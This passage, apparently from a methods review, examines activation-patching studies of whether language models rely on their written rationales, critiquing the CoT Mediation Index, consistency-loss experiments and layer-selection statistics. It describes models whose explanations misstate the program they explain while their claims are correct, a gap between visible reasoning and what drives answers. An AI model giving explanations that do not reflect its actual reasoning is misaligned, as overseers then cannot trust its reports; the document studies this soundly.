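So the same patch makes X look more dependent on its rationale by three scores and Y by three others. Running the model takes most of the compute and calculating another score adds almost none, so there is little reason to report only one. Publishing the probabilities before and after the patch is even better, because readers can then calculate the other scores themselves.

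### Control patches

Overwriting hidden states can disrupt the model whatever the new values are, and every score above includes any such disruption. A control patch estimates it by making a change of the same size where the change shouldn't affect the answer.

An experiment by Ananthula and Kumarappan shows why the effect of patching a rationale should be compared with the effect of patching random tokens. They fine-tuned GPT-2 to read a mathematical proof and a short rationale, then state whether Lean, a program that checks proofs, would accept the proof. In a version whose extra training used random labels, patching the rationale shifted the logit of the model's verdict by 6.1, which by itself would suggest a strong influence, but patching random tokens shifted it by 13.6.

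The CoT Mediation Index (CMI), which Sathyanarayanan and colleagues introduced in February 2026, has a control built in. At each layer they measure two drops in the log-probability of a reference answer. The rationale drop, R, comes from patching the rationale's positions with states from a run without one. The control drop, C, comes from doing the same at an equal number of randomly chosen other positions, averaged over several draws (eight by default). If a patch raises the probability, they count the drop as zero. Then

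CMI = max(0, R − C) / (R + C).

If R + C is below 0.0001, the CMI is set to zero. If it is between 0.0001 and 0.001, the divisor is 0.001 instead of R + C. The bypass score is 1 − CMI.

| Rationale drop R | Control drop C | R − C | CMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.5 |
| 0.0009 | 0 | 0.0009 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 0.2 |

With drops of R = 0.9 and C = 0.3, the rationale patch cuts the answer's probability to 41 per cent of its original value. With drops of 0.09 and 0.03, it cuts the probability only to 91 per cent, yet the CMI is 0.5 in both cases. The floors are too low to prevent this. In the third row, the patch reduces the probability by less than a tenth of one per cent, but the CMI is 0.9. The last row has the largest excess over the control and the lowest CMI. The CMI measures how specific an effect is to the rationale's positions, so a reader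 also needs R − C to know how big the effect is.

The choice of control positions is also a problem, because the "other" positions include the question. If a model relied equally on the question and the rationale, R and C could be equal, the CMI would be zero and the bypass score would be 1, as if the model had ignored the rationale. There also aren't enough other positions to match the rationale if it is longer than the rest of the prompt. A cleaner control would patch the same positions with states from a different rationale for the same answer.

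Counting negative drops as zero hides misleading rationales. If a rationale pushes the model away from the reference answer, removing it raises that answer's probability, but the index records no effect.

### What the index showed in eleven models

Sathyanarayanan and colleagues computed the CMI at every layer of eleven open models from the Phi, Qwen and DialoGPT families. Their main test used StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that take several facts to answer. They show results for 20 questions per model, which were the first 20 in the file, not a random sample. The rationales were facts and reasoning steps that came with the dataset, not text the models wrote, so the test measures dependence on supplied text, which may differ from dependence on a model's own reasoning.

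Three rows of their summary table are unsafe to use. The rows for phi-2 and Qwen3-0.6B are identical, down to the list of active layers (29 to 31). Qwen3-0.6B has only 28 layers, so the figures can't be its own, and they may be phi-2's. The table also gives Phi-3.5-mini-instruct 36 layers, with effects in the last three, but that model has 32. These are the other eight models, with layers numbered from 0:

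| Model | Layers | Mean CMI | Layers with an average CMI above zero | Active layers per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-mini-MoE-instruct | 32 | 0.1230 | 0–31 | 27.03% |
| Phi-4-mini-reasoning | 32 | 0.0820 | 1, 2, 4, 8, 10, 12, 14–16, 21–31 | 12.66% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 28 | 0.0555 | 0–8, 26, 27 | 8.21% |
| DialoGPT-large | 36 | 0.0137 | 0–2 | 1.94% |
| phi-1_5 | 24 | 0.0092 | 21, 22 | 1.25% |
| phi-4 | 40 | 0.0065 | 3–5, 38 | 0.75% |
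| Qwen3-8B | 36 | 0.0014 | 33 | 0.14% |
| Qwen3-4B | 36 | 0.0000 | none | 0.00% |

In most of these models the effect is confined to a few layers, early in DialoGPT-large and late in phi-1_5. Sathyanarayanan and colleagues call these bands "reasoning windows", a term they describe as only a heuristic. Some of the windows are based on very little data. For Qwen3-8B, 20 prompts and 36 layers give 720 scores, and 0.14 per cent of 720 is one, so its whole window at layer 33 comes from a single prompt.

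The table lists the last layer as active in Phi-mini-MoE-instruct, Phi-4-mini-reasoning and Qwen3-1.7B, the three models with the highest scores, but patching the rationale at that layer can't change the answer. The layer numbers may be off by one. A more worrying possibility is that some patches covered the positions from which the model produces its answer. This could happen when the software can't find the rationale in a prompt, because it then patches the last few tokens.

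The comparison most relevant to training is between Phi-4-mini-reasoning, with a mean score of 0.0820, and phi-4, with 0.0065. The smaller model scores about 13 times as high although phi-4 is nearly four times its size, and Sathyanarayanan and colleagues suggest that its training for reasoning is the cause. The reported percentages correspond to 81 non-zero scores out of 640 for Phi-4-mini-reasoning and 6 out of 800 for phi-4. The non-zero scores averaged about 0.65 in the smaller model and 0.87 in phi-4, so the reasoning model's mean is higher because its scores were non-zero more often. The two models also differ in size, depth and many other aspects of their training, so a controlled comparison is still needed to test the suggested cause.

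Phi-mini-MoE-instruct is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a selection of specialised sub-networks. It showed an effect at every layer. Sathyanarayanan and colleagues suggest that this routing spreads the rationale's influence across the network, but this is a guess, because the study included only one such model.

They also tried TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat popular misconceptions. For each of ten questions, they scored a true answer and a false one. Seventeen of the 20 scores were exactly zero and the highest was 0.009, which they describe as near-total bypass. But these prompts contained no rationale to bypass, only an instruction to think step by step between the question and the answer.

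The prompts for GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, did contain worked solutions. On 20 of these problems, the CMI of DialoGPT-large, a model built for casual conversation, ranged from 0 to 0.87 and averaged 0.37, compared with an average of 0.014 on StrategyQA. The two averages were put together differently, but a model's CMI still evidently depends a great deal on the task.

Sathyanarayanan and colleagues acknowledge that patching may disrupt a model in ways that their control does not remove, especially in deep layers. Because patching takes a lot of compute, they tested fewer prompts and models, which reduced statistical power. They also warn that a low score at one layer does not necessarily mean that the model did not use the rationale.

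### Sampling error

Twenty questions leave a lot of room for chance. For a follow rate p measured on n pairs, the textbook 95 per cent interval is p ± 1.96√(p(1 − p)/n). If none of 20 pairs follows the donor, this runs from 0 to 0, as if the experimenter had proved that the rationale never matters. The Wilson interval, with z = 1.96, avoids this:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n).

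The 95 per cent Wilson interval runs from 0 to 16 per cent for 0 out of 20, and from 58 to 92 per cent for 16 out of 20. Qwen3-4B's zeros on all 20 questions are therefore compatible with a measurable effect on up to 16 per cent of similar questions. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) recommends Wilson or Bayesian intervals for small samples. In simulations of yes-or-no data, *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) found that the Wilson interval and the Jeffreys interval, which is Bayesian, did best.

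For scores that aren't yes or no, experimenters often use the bootstrap. They draw thousands of new samples from their data, each the same size as the original and with repeats allowed, and compute the score for each. The interval is the middle 95 per cent of these scores. Ye and colleagues did this for 100 problems per task. On GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B scored 96.7, with an interval from 69 to 122. A score of 69 means that corrupting a step removes about two-thirds of the right answer's lead, and a score of 122 means that another answer has overtaken it.

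Effects also vary from one input to another, even when they are measured exactly. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) computed the exact effects of the connections inside GPT-2 small and found that the standard deviation of these effects across inputs was often about half the mean. With that much spread, an average over 20 inputs has a margin of error of more than a fifth of its value.

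The sample size is the number of problems, regardless of the number of patches on each. In *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026), for example, the bootstrap resamples matched pairs of inputs and keeps all runs on a pair together. Twenty prompts tested at 32 layers give 640 scores but only 20 independent observations. Repeating the control patch eight times makes the control estimate less noisy but doesn't increase the sample size. When comparing two models, it helps to test both on the same problems and analyse the difference on each, because this cancels much of the variation between problems.

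All these intervals are valid only if the experimenter fixed the sample size in advance. Someone who checks after every hundred runs and stops when the result looks good will too often report a result that is due to chance. Asiaee offers intervals that remain valid under constant checking and can still be narrow. For patches in GPT-2 small, after 2,000 runs, a method that uses only the sample size gave a margin of 0.07, and one that adapts to the observed spread gave 0.005.

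None of this covers variation between training runs. Retraining the same network with different random starting weights and a different order of examples produces a model that may use its rationale to a different degree. Suppose three such runs have follow rates of 0.45, 0.60 and 0.75, each measured on thousands of pairs. The mean is 0.60, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.23 to 0.97. Adding pairs would hardly narrow the interval, so more training runs are needed. This matters for claims about a kind of training, though not for claims about a particular released model. The two-layer experiment by Ananthula and Kumarappan has only one run of each kind of training.

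### Choosing the best layer

Researchers who patch every layer often report the one with the largest effect. That layer is likely to be one where chance helped, so its score will tend to be too high. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula for this bias in a different setting, the choice of the best among several proposed changes to an AI system, and the formula carries over. The best score overstates the true effect by an average of

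(1 − h²) × σ × κ,

where σ is the standard deviation of the measured scores, h² is the share of their variance that reflects real differences, and κ is the average maximum of as many draws from a standard normal distribution as there are candidates. For 32 layers, κ is about 2.07.

Suppose the true follow rate is 0.30 at all 32 layers and the experimenter tests 20 pairs at each. Chance alone gives the measured rates a standard deviation of 0.10. Here h² is zero because the layers don't differ, yet the best layer will show a rate of about 0.51. Now suppose the layers do differ, the measured rates have a standard deviation σ of 0.20, and three-quarters of their variance is real. The best layer's measured rate will still be about 0.10 too high. In practice, layers tested on the same pairs tend to share errors, which reduces the bias but doesn't eliminate it.

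The simplest remedy is to choose the layer on one half of the pairs and measure the effect on the other half. Asiaee suggests wider intervals, with the permitted error rate divided equally among the 32 layers. A bootstrap has to repeat the choice of layer in every resample, or its intervals will be calculated as if the layer had been fixed beforehand. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* does not repeat its choice of attention heads, and states that its intervals hold only for the heads selected. That can be a serious restriction. When Méloux and colleagues resampled their data and repeated the search for important connections, any two of the resulting sets had, on average, only 56 per cent of their combined connections in common.

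The same bias can affect the choice of a step in the rationale. Ye and colleagues define a "reasoning horizon" as the step whose corruption has the largest average effect, and place it 70 to 85 per cent of the way through the rationale. They also found the step after which the effect falls most steeply, and it was within one step of the horizon. But both estimates come from the same 100 problems per task, so the peak might fall elsewhere in a new sample. On the logic puzzles, two of the three models peaked at the last of 16 steps, so there were no later steps for the horizon to mark off.

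Steering adds another choice, the strength α. Trying five strengths at each of 32 layers gives 160 candidates, which makes a large effect more likely to appear by chance. A search for the largest effect also tends to select the strength that damages the model most. Adding a random direction of the same length, at the same layer and strength, shows how much of the effect comes from damage.

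## An experiment on two-layer models trained with and without a rationale objective

Phi-4-mini-reasoning scored far higher than phi-4 on the CoT Mediation Index, but the two models differ in too many ways for us to attribute the gap to training. Ananthula and Kumarappan avoid this problem by training their own networks with the same design and dataset, changing only one term of the training objective. The networks in their central experiment are tiny, with two layers and 64 numbers in each hidden state.

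### The consistency loss

Each training example is one text in three parts: a context, a rationale and a claim. The context states the problem, and a program called a verifier computes the right claim. In some of the later experiments the verifier is a proof checker or a Go engine. In the two-layer experiment it is just a lookup, because every example belongs to one of eight categories and the category determines the claim. (Ananthula and Kumarappan call the categories latent states, which is easily confused with hidden states.)

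If the context already identifies the category, ordinary training gives the network no particular reason to use the rationale. Ananthula and Kumarappan therefore add a second task. They average the hidden states hᵢ over the positions S of the rationale,

z = (1/|S|) Σ hᵢ, for i in S,

and pass z to a linear classifier, the "consistency head", which has to predict the verifier's result. The full training loss is

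L = L_LM + λ_claim L_claim + λ_cons L_cons.

L_LM penalises errors in predicting the next token, and L_cons, the consistency loss, penalises the classifier's errors. In settings that supervise the claim separately, L_claim penalises errors in the claim. In the two-layer experiment, λ_cons is 0.5. L_cons trains both the network and the classifier, so the network learns to produce rationale states from which a classifier can easily recover the right claim.

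A network can satisfy this loss without using the words of the rationale. The rationale's positions can attend to the context, so the network could work out the claim from the context and store it at those positions, without raising the loss or making the classifier less accurate.

### Pooled spans and controls

Three versions of the model were trained with a consistency loss. The classifier averages the hidden states of only the rationale in the first, the full sequence in the second, and only earlier tokens in the third. A fourth version, the baseline, has no consistency loss. After 30 passes through 5,120 examples, all four versions gave the right claim every time. The classifier was right every time in the three versions with the loss, and 8.8 per cent of the time in the baseline.

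The 8.8 per cent score is poor evidence for Ananthula and Kumarappan's conclusion that the baseline "stopped reading rationales". In the formula above, only L_cons trains the classifier, so without it the classifier would presumably keep its random starting weights. Guessing among eight categories gives 12.5 per cent, and an untrained classifier should score near that whatever the hidden states contain. Testing whether the baseline's hidden states contained the category would require freezing the network and training a new probe on those states.

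Some of the controls are more informative than others. In a shorter training run, a classifier trained on the states of the claim instead of the rationale reached only 43 per cent accuracy, which suggests that the choice of span matters. In a harder version of the task, rationales for different categories shared about half of their tokens, and the classifier was still always right for the models trained with the loss. A third control paired each rationale with a random claim at test time, and accuracy fell to about one in eight. Ananthula and Kumarappan take this to rule out memorised templates, but no classifier could do better than one in eight at predicting a random label from a rationale, so the control would detect only a leak of the label itself.

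### Patching after each layer

In the patching test, Ananthula and Kumarappan checked whether the model's own claim, rather than the classifier's prediction, depends on the rationale's hidden states. They patched the whole rationale after each layer separately, in 64 pairs of texts from different categories. After each patch, they recorded the most probable next token at the marker just before the claim.

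In the published table the donor is the "original" sequence and the recipient the "swapped" one, so a claim that "follows original" is one that followed the patch. These are the results of patching after the first layer, converted back to counts, with 95 per cent Wilson intervals added:

| Version | Donor's claim | Recipient's claim | Neither | Follow rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
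| No consistency loss | 20 | 44 | 0 | 31% | 21–43% |
| Loss on rationale only | 57 | 7 | 0 | 89% | 79–95% |
| Loss on full sequence | 48 | 16 | 0 | 75% | 63–84% |
| Loss on earlier tokens only | 47 | 16 | 1 | 73% | 62–83% |

After the second and final layer, the follow rate was 0 per cent for every version.

The difference between the baseline and the versions trained with the loss is too large to be explained by the choice of pairs. Even the smallest gap, 73 against 31 per cent, has a 95 per cent interval of roughly 25 to 56 percentage points. The ranking of the three versions trained with the loss is much less certain, because their intervals overlap.

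These intervals assume that the 64 pairs are independent, which isn't quite true. With eight categories, there are only 56 ways to pair a donor category with a different recipient category, so some pairings must repeat. The results may also cluster by category. If the baseline always followed the patch for two or three of the eight donor categories and never for the others, its follow rate would be 25 or 38 per cent, close to the observed 31 per cent. A table of results by category would show whether this happened.

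This test had no control patch, but the answers make it unlikely that the patch only disrupted the model. If it had, the model should sometimes have given one of the six claims that belong to neither text. In all 20 pairs where the baseline's claim changed, it changed to the donor's. The donor's states must therefore have contained information about the donor's category, even in the baseline, where the classifier scored below chance.

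### The zero after the final layer

No attention remains after the final layer to carry the new states to the marker, so no experiment was needed to show that a patch must come early enough for later layers to pass it on. Ananthula and Kumarappan treat the zeros as confirming this. They also explain the zeros by saying that a patch at the last layer comes too late, because the model "has already committed to a prediction".

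Ding, Shi and Zhang (2026) prove the general result in *Two Vectors Replace In-Context Demos*, which studies how to adapt a model to a task by adding vectors to its prompt. If the prompt's states are changed after the last layer and the stored attention data is left unchanged, the change can affect only the first token of the answer, and only if it is made at the prompt's final token. A model would score zero on this test whether it took its claim entirely from the rationale or ignored the rationale. The interval for 0 out of 64, which runs up to 6 per cent, is also uninformative here, since a million pairs would still give zero.

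The zeros are still a useful check on the software, because any other value would have meant that the patch had also affected the marker. They also confirm that the two texts in every pair called for different claims. But they leave only one informative place to patch in this experiment, after the first layer. Networks with dozens of layers have many such places, and these results do not show how the effect varies across them.

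### What the baseline's 31 per cent could mean

In 69 per cent of pairs, the baseline kept the recipient's claim even though the patch replaced its rationale states after the first layer with the donor's. The baseline may have taken the category from the context, which the patch did not change. Or it may have used the recipient's rationale through the marker, if the marker picked up that rationale in the first layer, before the patch.

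A patch before the first layer would distinguish between these explanations. There, a token's vector depends only on the token and its position, so replacing the vectors has the same effect as replacing the words. As Ding and colleagues note, only a change made there can act through every layer.

| Donor's rationale patched in | If the baseline uses the context | If it uses the rationale in the first layer |
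|---|---|---|
| After the first layer (31% followed) | Mostly the recipient's claim | Mostly the recipient's claim |
| Before the first layer | Mostly the recipient's claim | Mostly the donor's claim |

Ananthula and Kumarappan report a test very close to this missing patch elsewhere in their appendix. When they swapped the rationale text, 0 per cent of claims from the baseline with the same amount of training followed the new text. If the context stayed in place during that swap, the baseline's claims came from the context and the rationale's words had no effect.

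Donor states changed 20 of the 64 claims (31 per cent), although donor words changed none. The most likely source of the difference is the donor's context, which the donor's rationale positions had already attended to in the first layer, whereas a text swap brings in only the words. If donor states taken from a run with the recipient's context lowered the follow rate to nearly zero, that would confirm this explanation.

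I would not rest much on the 0 per cent alone, though.

Under a similar heading, the same appendix lists 100 per cent for the baseline on the harder version of the task, which has overlapping vocabulary. The two figures may come from different tests, or the two baselines may have learned different behaviours. Patching before the first layer, in the same models and on the same 64 pairs, would show which explanation is right.

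The same question applies to the 73 to 89 per cent. The consistency loss clearly made the claim depend more on the hidden states at the rationale's positions, but those states might hold either the rationale's content or a copy of the category taken from the context. In the two-layer models trained with the loss, the classifier always followed a swapped rationale, which suggests that the rationale's words mattered. A related experiment suggests the opposite. The model wrote a rationale and then a number, and the classifier predicted the range in which the number fell. It was right every time, and Ananthula and Kumarappan call this their strongest coupling result. But when they swapped in another example's rationale, the classifier always gave the original label rather than the swapped rationale's. If the table's columns are labelled correctly, the information at the rationale's positions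 came from the context.

### One training run per version

Each version of the two-layer model comes from one training run, with random seed 42. The seed sets the starting weights and the order of the examples, and in networks this small it can determine which of two equally good strategies the network learns.

In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 transformers to classify strings of parentheses. The networks had one to three layers and a width of 64. Two rules fit all the training data. One counts a string as valid if it has as many closing as opening parentheses, and the other also requires the parentheses to be properly nested. Every network reached at least 99 per cent accuracy on strings like those in training. On strings where the rules give different answers, such as one that starts with a closing parenthesis, the networks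 fell into distinct groups. Those with two or three layers could learn either rule, depending on their settings and random seed.

The context and the rationale are much like those two rules. If both identify the category, a network can be right every time by using either, and the training data do not favour one over the other. Another seed might therefore give a baseline that follows the patch in 80 per cent of pairs, or in only 5 per cent. Li and colleagues trained 15 networks for each combination of settings. Training 15 of each version here would take little compute, since the two-layer models run on an ordinary processor.

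### Proof checking with GPT-2

For a less artificial test, Ananthula and Kumarappan used their GPT-2 models that predict Lean's verdict on a proof. For one theorem, the task is to prove "p and q" from proofs of p and of q. The correct proof combines the two, and a broken one includes only the proof of p. They trained the models on 1,000 examples and tested them on 200, all built from six theorem templates.

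The experiment paired correct proofs with negative rationales and broken proofs with positive ones to test which part of the text determined the classifier's prediction. A classifier trained on the rationale's states followed the rationale in 100 per cent of cases and the proof in 1 per cent. A classifier trained on the proof's states did the reverse. The separation is clear, but the rationales came from fixed pools of positive and negative phrases, so the rationale classifier only had to distinguish approving sentences from disapproving ones.

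When training included the loss on the rationale, the classifier was right about all 200 test examples, but the model's own claim was right about only 64 per cent of them. The rationale's states contained the right verdict every time, but the model evidently often failed to use it.

Tiwari, Davis and Sinha (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, found a similar gap in a larger model, Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, which had not been specially trained to have one. They compared the features used by a probe that detects whether a statement is true with the features that affect the model's output. The two sets overlapped by only about 12 per cent. Ablating features in both sets changed the output in up to 27 per cent of cases, compared with 6 per cent for features used only by the probe and 1 per cent for random features.

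Ananthula and Kumarappan also patched the rationale in the Lean models and measured how much this shifted the logits for the model's claim and the logits of the classifier. The "excess" is the shift minus the shift from patching random tokens.

| Version | Model's claims correct | Shift in claim | Excess | Shift in classifier | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No consistency loss | 52.5% | 3.7 | 5.1 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
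| Loss on rationale | 64.0% | 5.3 | 9.8 | 11.6 | 4.5 |
| Loss on full sequence | 99.0% | 9.2 | 5.5 | 7.9 | 0.2 |
| Loss on proof | 91.5% | 1.4 | −5.2 | 0.0 | −3.8 |
| Loss on rationale, random labels | 77.5% | 6.1 | −7.5 | −0.1 | 0.0 |
| Loss on wrong span | 54.0% | 9.6 | 10.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

They base their argument on the classifier, where the version with the loss on the rationale stands out. But the classifier takes the rationale's states as input, so changing those states will almost certainly affect it. Even there, random tokens account for 7.1 of the 11.6. A user would see the claim, and on the claim the version with the largest excess is a control trained on the wrong span. The version with the loss on the full sequence does little better than the one with no loss. The Lean results therefore don't confirm the effect on claims that the two-layer models showed.

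The results also show how much a single training run can mislead. The version trained on random labels got 77.5 per cent of its claims right, compared with 64 per cent for the version trained on correct labels. Random labels can't teach a model anything about proofs, and with 200 test examples the gap is too wide for the choice of questions to explain it. Much of it probably comes from random variation between training runs.

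### Go commentary and the attention mask

In the Go experiment, a four-layer network receives a board position and a commentary, and the verifier is KataGo, a strong Go program that estimates each side's chance of winning. The classifier must place that chance in one of ten ranges. It was right 81.1 per cent of the time with the full set of losses, 25.1 per cent without the consistency loss and 16.0 per cent with random labels. When the experimenters replaced the commentary with one from another position, the classifier's answer matched the new commentary 55 per cent of the time and the original label 14 per cent.

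This result is less impressive than it sounds because of how the commentary was written. Ananthula and Kumarappan collected reviews by human players, and print one as their example, but according to their appendix the commentary for this network came from templates that draw on KataGo's estimate. The texts were therefore written using the answer, and a classifier could recover it from the wording without understanding the board. The consistency loss also did not improve the network's separate numerical estimate of the winning chance, whose correlation with KataGo's figure was 0.994 with the loss and 0.995 without it.

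The attention mask was meant for larger Go models, with 3 and 20 billion parameters. It keeps claim tokens from attending to the board or to one another, and limits them to a window of the commentary. Ananthula and Kumarappan write that this makes it "structurally impossible" for the claim to bypass the explanation.

That is true of the explanation's positions but not of its words, since the states at those positions can also carry facts about the board. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *CASE*, use a similar mask, which stops answer tokens from attending to the question in every layer, and they say that information about the question can remain in the rationale's states. They count this information as passing through the rationale, and edit the visible text separately to test whether the words support the answer. When they instead deleted the question before the model answered, leaving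 it only the rationale's words, accuracy was lower than with the mask, as one would expect if the states held something useful that the words left out.

The published Go results don't compare a model with and without the mask, so they can't show how large the mask's effect is. The 20-billion-parameter model averaged 56 per cent accuracy across nine kinds of claim, partly because it favoured common labels.

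### Evidence for factual statements

FEVER is a dataset of factual statements, each with a passage of evidence and a label: supported, refuted or not enough information. The evidence serves as the rationale. With GPT-2 and the loss on the evidence, the classifier was right about 44 per cent of the time, not far above the 33 per cent expected from guessing. When the experimenters kept the statement and swapped the evidence, the classifier followed the new evidence in 46 per cent of cases and kept the original label in 23 per cent. The model's own labels were right 81 per cent of the time, so it must have relied on much more than this classifier could extract from the evidence.

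A classifier that averaged over the full sequence did far better, reaching 99 per cent in a network trained from scratch. Ananthula and Kumarappan attribute this to shortcuts in the wording of the statement, but their own control makes that doubtful. When the evidence changed and the statement stayed the same, this classifier followed the change 98 per cent of the time, so it could not have relied on the statement alone. Either it used the evidence, or the full sequence included the label it was supposed to predict.

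### Correct claims beside explanations of other algorithms

The widest gap between hidden states and text appeared when the models explained code. Each example contains a short program, an explanation in English and twelve claims about the program, such as its running time, the kind of algorithm it uses and whether it handles empty input. With the consistency loss, classifiers recovered the right claims from the explanation's hidden states 98.6 per cent of the time on average, compared with 28.6 per cent without it. The loss helped most with detailed claims. Accuracy on the kind of algorithm rose from 13 to 99 per cent, while accuracy on the yes-or-no question of whether the program changes its input was already 77 per cent without the loss.

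The explanations described programs other than the ones the models were given. For selection sort, which repeatedly finds the smallest remaining item and takes time proportional to n², a model stated the correct running time in its structured claims, but its explanation read, "Computes the sum of a list with a single pass", and gave a running time proportional to n. In a repeat of the twelve-claim experiment, a model described a text-encryption program as a search for palindromes and a test for prime numbers as binary search. About 18 per cent of the explanations that Ananthula and Kumarappan reviewed gave the right running time, compared with the 33 per cent expected from guessing among three options.

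They tested two simple hypotheses about the failure. One was that the model was too weak to write a proper explanation. Pretraining should then have helped, but a pretrained GPT-2 and an identical network trained from scratch did equally badly over three seeds each. The other was that the consistency loss carried too little weight, but raising λ_cons from 1 to 10,000 made no difference to the text. The classifier was already perfect after the first pass through the data, so this loss was close to zero and multiplying it had almost no effect.

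The training data provide a third explanation. Ananthula and Kumarappan trained the models on programs paired with mismatched explanations, so the models learned to describe the wrong algorithm. The researchers acknowledge this, but argue that the experiment still shows that a loss on hidden states can't make the text more accurate. That seems right, at least when the text training favours inaccurate explanations so strongly. We can't tell from these data whether the same loss would leave explanations unfaithful in a model trained on accurate ones.

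In the code experiment, a probe recovered the right answer almost perfectly from the hidden states at the positions of an explanation about something else. The experiment included no patching, so we don't know whether the correct claims depended on those hidden states or came directly from the program.

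## How the effect varies with depth in larger models

Published results for models with dozens of layers seem to disagree about which layers matter, largely because the teams changed different positions. Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, found that patching a single early layer of GPT-oss-20B often changed the model's verdict. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, mostly found their largest effects between the middle and the end of the network.

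### How information moves from the rationale to the answer

Attention copies information from the rationale's positions to later ones, layer by layer. Once the information needed for the answer has reached the position that produces it, the rationale's positions no longer affect the answer. Patching the rationale's positions should therefore change the answer less at deeper layers, while patching the answer position should change it more.

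Take an invented three-layer model. Its input is the question A=2+B, B=1+3, then the rationale B=4, then "A=". It reaches the answer in three steps:

1. In layer 1, the position of the 4 reads the "B=" before it and now holds "B is 4".
2. In layer 2, the final "=" copies "B is 4" from that position.
3. In layer 3, the final "=" reads the 2 in the question, adds it and gives 6.

The donor's question has B=2+4 instead and its rationale is B=6, so its answer is 8. These are the recipient's answers after a patch:

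| Place of the patch | Whole rationale patched | Final "=" patched |
|---|---|---|
| Before layer 1 | 8 | 6 |
| After layer 1 | 8 | 6 |
| After layer 2 | 6 | 8 |
| After layer 3 | 6 | 8 |

Before layer 1, the states represent only the words, so patching all of them is the same as writing B=6 into the recipient's text. Patching after layer 1 still gives 8, because the final "=" has not yet attended to the rationale. In a real model the match is less exact, because later positions may already contain information from the old words, and the donor's rationale states may contain information from the donor's question. Both differences tend to grow with depth, so patching the whole rationale after the first few layers is close to a text edit and reveals little more than one would.

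This only works if the patch covers every position of the rationale. Suppose the rationale is "B=4, A=2+4" and the experimenter patches only "B=4". An early patch then has the same effect as changing the text to "B=6, A=2+4", and a model that adds the last two numbers will still answer 6.

The network's design fixes the results at both ends of each column, so we can learn about a particular model only from the results in between. At the start of the network, patching the whole rationale is the same as swapping its words, and at the end it has no effect. Patching the final "=" has no effect at the start, because both runs have the same token there, and produces the donor's answer at the end.

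### Patches at the rationale's positions

Kudo and colleagues patched one equation at a time, in groups of four layers, on 2,000 arithmetic problems much like this one. In Qwen2.5-7B, the final answer depended strongly on the states of the rationale and very little on those of the question. When the model was about to write the 5 in "B=5", patching "B=2+3" in the rationale changed that number, but patching the same equation in the question had almost no effect. The contrast was clearest in the Qwen family, apart from Qwen2.5-Math-7B. In other families, the 5 also depended weakly on the question.

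A patch worked only if it covered a recent equation: the one the model was completing, the last one to state the necessary sum, or the last one to state the value of a variable the model needed. For example, the 5 in "A=1+5" depended strongly on "B=5" but not on "B=2+3". Kudo and colleagues infer that the model looked up the result it had written down rather than adding 2 and 3 again.

Part of this pattern follows from the design of the experiment. Kudo and colleagues kept the recipient's text fixed, so when they patched an early step, the later lines still contained the old numbers. In ordinary use, an early step can affect the answer by changing the lines that the model writes after it, so a low success rate for "B=2+3" doesn't show that the step was useless. The high success rate for the equation that the model was completing also needs careful interpretation, because that equation includes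 the final "=", where a late patch brings in the donor's answer in any case.

Kudo and colleagues compare positions using the highest success rate over the seven groups of layers. With 2,000 problems, chance adds little to that maximum, but reporting only the maximum leaves out the depth at which each equation mattered.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) show the handover between positions more clearly in *From Reasoning to Answer*. They studied three models that DeepSeek trained on the outputs of R1, its large reasoning model: R1-Llama-8B, R1-Qwen-7B and R1-Qwen-1.5B. OpenAI's o1 wrote 200 pairs of problems, such as "Considering sides of pentagon, which is correct: 5 or 6?" and the same question about a hexagon. The researchers dropped pairs with candidate answers of more than one token and pairs on which a model wrote too much. This left 59 pairs for R1-Llama-8B, 67 for R1-Qwen-7B and only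 22 for R1-Qwen-1.5B.

They then padded the two texts of each pair to the same length and ended every rationale with a standard phrase stating the answer. They patched the stated answer in that phrase and, separately, the last tokens before the model's final answer, one layer at a time. They scored each patch by normalised logit recovery, where 1 means the patch moved the recipient's logits all the way to the donor's.

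Patching the stated answer scored up to about 0.5. This effect faded in later layers, at about the depth where the effect of patching the answer position began to rise. The same pattern appeared in all three models and with both closing phrases tested. The crossover also falls near the layers whose attention heads attend most to the rationale, which are layers 8 to 16 in R1-Llama-8B, 14 to 22 in R1-Qwen-7B and 12 to 20 in R1-Qwen-1.5B. These results match the prediction from the toy trace.

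Zhang and colleagues describe the patch as highly effective at flipping the answer, but a score of 0.5 is only halfway. If the two runs favour opposite answers equally strongly, that score leaves the model undecided. On the word-swap view, the score may stop there because an early patch of one token amounts to changing one word, and the rest of the rationale still supports the other answer.

The experiment also tests a narrow kind of dependence. The patched token is the rationale's conclusion, which appears in a phrase the researchers supplied. A model that copied the conclusion without using anything above it would show the same crossover. The effect was larger when the closing phrase contained "boxed{", which also comes immediately before the final answer. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the repetition activates induction heads, attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current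 text and copy whatever came next.

The curves may also describe only the model's less certain answers, because of how they filtered the texts. Padding can change a model's answer, so they discarded texts with a logit difference above 5 in either direction after padding. As described, this rule removes the cases in which the model was most confident.

Sun and colleagues patched the hidden states of text that the model had not written. They studied how well reasoning models grade mathematics, using 1,001 solutions with a valid answer but flawed reasoning, such as shuffled steps or a missing step. For the patching experiment, they took solutions that a model had wrongly passed and made a copy of each with the answer increased by one. They copied the hidden states of the wrong answer's tokens into the run on the original solution, let the model write its evaluation, and counted how often the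 verdict changed to "incorrect".

Since the solution is not the model's own rationale, the results don't show how much a model relies on its own reasoning. But they do test the claim about word swaps, because Sun and colleagues also changed the answer in the text itself:

| Model | Answer changed in the text | States patched in all layers | States patched in one layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-oss-20B | 69.8% | 55.6% | 14.2% (layer 16) |
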